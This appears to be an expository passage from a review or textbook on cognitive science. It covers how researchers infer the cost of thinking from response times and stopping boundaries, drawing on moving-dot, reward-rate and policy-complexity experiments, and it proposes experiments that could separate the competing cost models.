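Comparisons between problems can show whether any cost of thinking would make a person's choices optimal. To estimate the size of that cost and how it changes during a decision, researchers also use how long the person takes. They assume that the person stops optimally and solve the stopping equation backwards for the cost. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, because the method counts any departure from optimal stopping as part of the cost.

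### From a boundary to a price

Suppose an observer sees the agent in the running example stop whenever *k* reaches 2 or −2. If the agent is optimal and its price is fixed, the price lies between 0.0044 and 0.0085. The observer gets only a range because *k* moves in whole steps. When evidence arrives continuously, an agent at its boundary is indifferent between stopping and thinking for a moment longer. The cost of that moment therefore equals the improvement it would bring:

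$$\mathrm{cost}=\mathbb{E}[V(m')\mid m]-U(m)\quad\text{for }m\text{ on the boundary}.$$

Since *V*(*m*′) depends on later costs, the observer starts from a time by which the agent has always decided and works backwards.

Usually the observer sees only choices and response times, and average response times alone are not enough to infer the cost. An agent that runs ten simulations a second and stops at a lead of 2 takes 0.36 seconds on average, but so does an agent that runs about nineteen a second and stops at a lead of 3. The observer can tell them apart by their accuracy, since the first is right about B 80% of the time and the second 89%. The observer also has to subtract the time the agent spends taking in the options and responding.

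### A cost that rises during a decision

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, applied this method to two monkeys and six people. The subjects watched a cloud of dots, some moving together to the left or right and the rest jumping about at random, and reported the shared direction as soon as they were ready. The share of dots moving together, called the motion strength, varied from trial to trial without warning.

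In the model, each short interval δ*t* brings a piece of evidence drawn from a normal distribution with mean μδ*t* and variance δ*t*. The sign of μ gives the direction and its size gives the strength. The viewer knows how common each strength is but not which one she is watching. Thinking has a cost *c*(*t*) per unit of time, which may change during the trial, so a decision at time $T_d$ has cost her $C(T_d)=\int_0^{T_d}c(t)\,dt$. She maximises

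$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[C(T_d)]}{\mathbb{E}[T_t]+\mathbb{E}[t_i]+\mathbb{E}[t_p]},$$

where *R* is the reward, $T_t$ the length of the trial, $t_i$ the pause before the next one and $t_p$ any extra delay after an error.

The full cost of watching for another moment is then $[c(t)+\rho]\,\delta t$, where ρ is the opportunity cost of time and *c*(*t*) covers all other costs. The term *c*(*t*) would be zero if lost time were the viewer's only cost, and a positive constant if thinking also had a fixed cost per unit of time.

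In the monkeys' task, a monkey that answered before a minimum time had to wait until then for its reward. If the minimum was one second, a monkey that was ready after 0.6 seconds could watch for another 0.2 seconds without delaying its reward or the next trial. Its opportunity cost was therefore zero until the minimum time and ρ afterwards. Drugowitsch and colleagues built the minimum into their equation because a modeller who ignored it would mistake this jump in cost for a change inside the monkey.

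In both the monkeys and the people, the inferred cost *c*(*t*) stayed level briefly and then rose. If the assumptions behind this inference hold, the result rules out a fixed cost, and it also rules out a constant reward rate as the only cost. It supports a cost that depends on how long the agent has been thinking, which is part of the agent's mental state.

### A falling boundary at a constant price

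A rising cost makes an agent accept weaker evidence as time passes, as in the earlier example of simulations with increasing costs. But an agent that doesn't know how hard its choice is should do the same even if the cost is constant.

Suppose B's chance of success could also be exactly 1/2, and the agent initially considers 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 equally likely. If the chance is 1/2, A and B are equally good, and the agent gains nothing by studying B. After *n* simulations, the probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2 are in the proportions

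$$2^{k/2}\;:\;2^{-k/2}\;:\;(9/8)^{n/2}.$$

Each pair of simulations that leaves *k* unchanged therefore multiplies the odds that the chance is 1/2, relative to either of the other values, by 9/8. After six simulations with three successes, the probability of 1/2 has risen from 0.33 to 0.42. The agent can expect to learn less from further simulations the longer it remains undecided.

At *k* = 1, another simulation helps only if it fails and the agent then continues from 0. Let each simulation cost 0.005.

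| Simulations so far, with *k* = 1 | Probability of returning to 0 | Net gain from continuing at 0 | Value of the next simulation before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.466 | 0.0112 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 0.468 | 0.0104 | 0.0049 |

The agent should continue after five simulations and stop after seven. Its boundary starts at 2 and falls to 1 at the seventh simulation. An observer who thought B's chance could only be 1/3 or 2/3 would infer that the cost of computation had risen from below 0.0085 to above 0.0085, although it stayed at 0.005 throughout.

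The best boundary also falls with time in the moving-dots task. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, calculate this for a viewer whose only cost is a constant reward rate. A viewer who is still undecided after a long look is probably watching weak motion, so further watching is less likely to help her. The artificial agent in *Signal neutrality, scalar property, and collapsing boundaries* also learned a falling boundary in a task with mixed difficulty and limited time.

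A falling boundary alone is therefore not evidence of a rising cost. Drugowitsch and colleagues have stronger evidence, because their model already includes the mixture of motion strengths and the rising *c*(*t*) accounts for what that mixture leaves unexplained. Their conclusion still assumes that the viewer knows the mixture and that the quality of her evidence stays constant throughout the trial. If her attention faded after a second, later evidence would be less informative. She should then stop sooner even if the cost were constant, but the fitted model would show a rising cost.

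Some models produce the same behaviour without moving the boundary. *Of monkeys and men* describes urgency gating, in which the agent multiplies its evidence *x* by an urgency signal *u*(*t*) that grows with time. If it stops when the product reaches *B*, then it stops when

$$x\ge\frac{B}{u(t)},$$

which is a falling boundary. Recordings from the brain can help to show how an animal applies its stopping rule. Drugowitsch and colleagues predicted that urgency signals would be the same for strong and weak motion, and recordings from the lateral intraparietal area of the cortex confirmed this. The finding supports a single stopping rule for all motion strengths, but it doesn't reveal why the rule becomes less strict.

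With more than two options, a boundary that stays fixed over time can still produce behaviour that looks like urgency. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* attributes this to the best boundaries being curved surfaces. The amount of evidence at which the agent stops depends on where it reaches the surface, and this can change with time. Models with fixed boundaries have also fit response times and accuracy well in many two-choice experiments. A modeller should therefore compare fixed and falling boundaries on the same data before inferring a cost. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* describes a similar error, in which a poorly chosen model makes people seem to adjust their decision strategy when they do not.

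### Hidden deadlines

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by changing the cost and watching how people respond. Kira and colleagues did this with four people who won a point for each correct answer about the moving dots and lost one for each error. The participants tried to earn as many points per minute as possible. They trained until their performance was stable, then completed ten baseline sessions. In the next twenty sessions, half the trials had a hidden deadline. If the participant had not answered by then, the trial ended without gain or loss, as it also did whenever a participant blinked. The last ten sessions had no deadlines. The experimenters did not tell the participants about these changes.

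One participant's scheduled deadlines had a minimum of 0.6 seconds and a mean of 1.48 seconds. The risk of cancellation peaked at 0.56 per second after about 1.45 seconds, then fell to about 0.1 per second by 2.5 seconds, because a trial that had lasted that long probably had no deadline. For a participant who has learned this pattern, the expected cost depends only on elapsed time, as in Frazier and Yu's model, so a cost that varies with the mental state is general enough to cover this case.

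To estimate each person's boundary, Kira and colleagues worked forward in time. At each instant they calculated what share of trials would cross a given boundary, then moved the boundary until this share matched the share of decisions the person had made at that instant. They did not have to assume that the boundary was level or falling.

The boundaries fell even in the baseline sessions, and they were lower and fell faster once there were deadlines. Response times dropped by 34% on average when no dots moved together and by 9% when the motion was strongest. Accuracy also fell slightly, but the drop was statistically reliable only when the researchers combined the data from all four participants. Three of the four became 15% to 40% faster within the first session, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. When the deadlines disappeared, three slowed down again, though not quite to their original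 speed.

These results show that people adjust their stopping rule when slow decisions become more costly. The results don't show what the cost was before the deadlines, because all four specifications predict faster decisions when a slow one might earn nothing.

Each participant earned about 99% of the highest possible rate, although their boundaries had different shapes. That is good evidence of sensible behaviour, but it makes the cost harder to infer, because small mistakes by the agent can lead to much larger errors in the estimated cost. In the running example with a delay of 100 steps, an agent that stops at 3 instead of 2 still earns 99.4% of the best rate. An observer who assumed 3 was optimal would infer a cost below 0.0044, when the true opportunity cost is 0.0053.

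### Changing the reward rate

An experimenter has to change what the agent earns elsewhere to separate a fixed price from the opportunity cost of time. The reward for the present choice, or stake, must stay separate from the average reward, since the two can have opposite effects. In the running example with a delay of 100, the best boundaries are as follows.

| Change | Fixed price | Reward rate as the price |
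|---|---|---|
| Double the stake of one choice | 3 | 3 |
| Double the reward rate but not the stake | 2 | 1 |
| Double both | 3 | 2 |

Otto and Daw tested this in three online experiments. In the first, 32 people judged which of two squares contained more dots and had at most 0.6 seconds to answer. Before each trial they saw how much a correct answer would earn, which varied randomly. They had twenty minutes to complete as many trials as they could. Otto and Daw estimated each person's reward rate with a running average in which a reward lost about two thirds of its weight after five minutes.

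When this average was one standard deviation higher, people answered about 0.9% faster, or 4 milliseconds in a typical response of 430, and their accuracy fell from about 65% to 61%. The amount on offer in the present trial had no reliable effect on speed or accuracy. The effect of the average fits a cost of time equal to the reward rate, while a constant cost predicts no such effect. Neither view easily explains why the present amount had no reliable effect, because both predict more thought when the stake is higher. The short time limit may have left people little room to think longer when more was on offer.

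Part of the effect on accuracy could be a statistical artefact. Since errors earn nothing, a run of correct answers raises the average reward. For a given accuracy over the whole session, that run also leaves fewer correct answers for the remaining trials. Someone who ignored the average reward could therefore appear less accurate when it was high. This artefact can't explain the faster responses, because the same reasoning predicts slower responses after a run of fast ones.

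In the second experiment, 50 people pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle, ignoring which side of the screen it was on. A rise of one standard deviation in the average reward made responses about 0.6% faster and lowered the odds of a correct answer by 10%. (These figures come from the regression tables; the paper's text reports a larger effect on speed and a coefficient of the opposite sign for accuracy.) When the circle was on the side opposite the correct key, people made more errors at a high average reward, even after Otto and Daw controlled for response time.

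In the third experiment, 33 people switched between judging a square's colour and judging its pattern. Taking longer did not make people more accurate in this task, yet a higher average reward still led to faster answers and more errors. A higher cost of time can explain the speed but not the errors. Otto and Daw suggest that people may withdraw effort by reflex when rewards are plentiful, even if this doesn't help them. If so, a modeller can't infer the cost by assuming that people stop optimally.

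Changing the delay between trials is a cleaner test because it alters the reward rate without altering the stakes. Otto and Daw report that earlier researchers had difficulty showing an effect this way. Liu and colleagues did find one in their experiment with 97 people, who matched their key presses to the images more closely when the pauses were longer. The opportunity-cost view predicts a change in this direction, while a fixed cost of computation predicts no change. However, longer pauses also give people time to rest or rehearse which key belongs to which image, so they may have made thinking easier as well as time less valuable.

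### Costs that remain when time is free

Liu and colleagues call the mutual information between image and key press the policy complexity, *I*. If a person earns *V*(*I*) per trial, takes a time *T*(*I*) to respond and has a mental cost *M*(*I*), the model assumes that she chooses *I* to maximise

$$\frac{V(I)-M(I)}{T(I)+\text{pause}}.$$

The study estimated from the data how response time rises with complexity, then tested a model in which the mental cost, *M*, was zero. In all four experiments, this model predicted that people would match their actions to the images much more closely than they did. The reduction in reward rate was therefore not the only cost in this model of people's behavior.

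The fourth experiment provides the most direct evidence, because every trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds. Participants could not complete more trials by answering faster, so time had no opportunity cost in task rewards. The 119 participants still showed less complexity than they needed to maximize their reward, and they showed more when the reward was higher. This is evidence against the idea that the only cost is the reward lost by taking longer. It doesn't rule out a broader opportunity cost, since a person who thinks less about the images can think about something else.

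The evidence that a mental cost exists is stronger than the evidence about its form. Liu and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, using a log score (higher is better).

| Experiment | Participants | Improvement from adding a linear cost | Further improvement from a quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pauses | 97 | 538 | 28 |
| Two, four or six images | 99 | 276 | 37 |
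| Two, six or seven images | 153 | 606 | 34 |
| Different rewards | 119 | 244 | 127 |

The quadratic cost brought the largest improvement in the experiment on rewards, where the model needed an additional assumption. In the low-reward condition, a perfect score earned less than a tenth of a cent more than getting everything wrong. Without the additional assumption, the model predicted that people would ignore the images, but they did not. Liu and colleagues assumed that people valued being right for its own sake, which may be true. They set the reward for a correct answer at 75% of its value in the high-reward condition, a figure they chose to make the model fit.

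Some of the apparent mental cost may also come from imperfect learning. A participant who has forgotten which key belongs to an image will show low complexity no matter how much effort she is willing to make. Forgetting alone would not make people respond to rewards, so at least some of the difference seems to be a choice. An experimenter could separate forgetting from choice by displaying the correct pairings throughout and measuring how much of the cost remains.

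*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reviews three explanations. The first is opportunity cost, as in the theory of Kurzban and colleagues. The second is how much a person has to change her beliefs or her tendency to act. The third is the energy the brain needs to reach and hold a particular pattern of activity, given how its regions are connected.

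Otto and colleagues test these ideas against the N-back task, in which a person sees a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. People find the task more effortful as *N* rises, and some will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. Opportunity cost alone does not explain this. If the best alternative is daydreaming, its value is the same whether the person is doing a 2-back or a 3-back task. A defender can reply that the 2-back task leaves more room for daydreaming than the 3-back task. Otto and colleagues object that the account then depends on exactly how one defines the forgone alternative, and may be too loosely specified to test.

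An experiment by Papadopetraki and others (2025) counts against the second explanation. According to the review, people preferred working-memory tasks that required frequent updating of what they held in mind to tasks that required holding the same contents for longer. If the cost came only from changing beliefs, we would expect the opposite preference. The result fits an opportunity cost that accumulates while a task occupies shared resources. It also fits an energy cost, because the brain may need energy to hold an unstable pattern as well as to reach it.

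The energy explanation has its own difficulty, because most of the brain's energy use doesn't depend on what a person is thinking about. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 80% of that maintains its baseline state, so about 4% of the body's total varies with mental activity. Otto and colleagues consider this large enough to matter. They also cite work in which removing a limit on energy production in the memory circuits of flies and mice improved long-term memory. This suggests that brains restrict their own energy use even when food is plentiful.

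In terms of the four specifications, the first explanation is a form of opportunity cost, while the other two make the cost depend on the mental state. Otto and colleagues propose calculating each cost from brain activity and comparing it with people's ratings of effort. They illustrated the method with artificial neural networks that performed either the 1-back or the 2-back task. All three measures were higher for the 2-back network, so making the task harder would not distinguish the explanations. The test would need tasks that the three measures rank differently. It would also explain only felt effort, which may differ from the cost that determines when a person stops.

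### Experiments that could decide

An experimenter could remove much of the guesswork by giving people this same choice between A and B. Participants would ask for simulated results one at a time, so the experimenter would see *k* directly. She would tell them that B's chance is either 1/3 or 2/3, so that a constant cost per result implies a constant boundary. She could then test changes for which the specifications make different predictions.

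The table below starts from a delay of 100 steps and a fixed cost of 0.0053. In the last column, the first simulation costs 0.0025 and each later one costs 0.0025 more than the one before.

| Condition | Fixed price | Reward rate as the price | Price rises with each simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Stop at 2 | Stop at 2 | Stop at 2, or at 1 from the third simulation |
| Delay of 200 steps | No change | Stop at 3 | No change |
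| Trials of equal length, however long the person thinks | No change | Continue until time runs out | No change |
| Four compulsory simulations that end with *k* = 0 | Stop at 2 | Stop at 2 | Stop at 1 |

The second and third conditions isolate the opportunity cost of time, and the fourth tests whether the cost grows during a decision. In the second condition, the experimenter should fill the extra delay with a simple task so that participants can't use it to rest. If people have several costs at once, as Drugowitsch and colleagues' model allows, their boundaries should lie between these predictions. With a longer delay, the boundary might then be higher but still fall over time.

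A cost that depends only on the agent's current belief would pass the fourth test unchanged, because the four simulations return the agent to its starting belief. To detect a constant cost per bit, the experimenter could multiply every payoff by ten while keeping all trials the same length. People should then wait for far stronger evidence if the cost is constant per bit than if it is fixed per simulation.

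None of these conditions tests whether modelling people requires a cost that varies with the world. An experimenter could test this with two screens, one that takes five seconds to show each result and one that takes half a second. Participants would start at the slow screen and could pay a small fee to switch before asking for any results. Like the agent that moves before it thinks, they should pay only if they expect to need many results. If they behave this way, the modeller has to include the current screen in the world state and add switching to the agent's actions.
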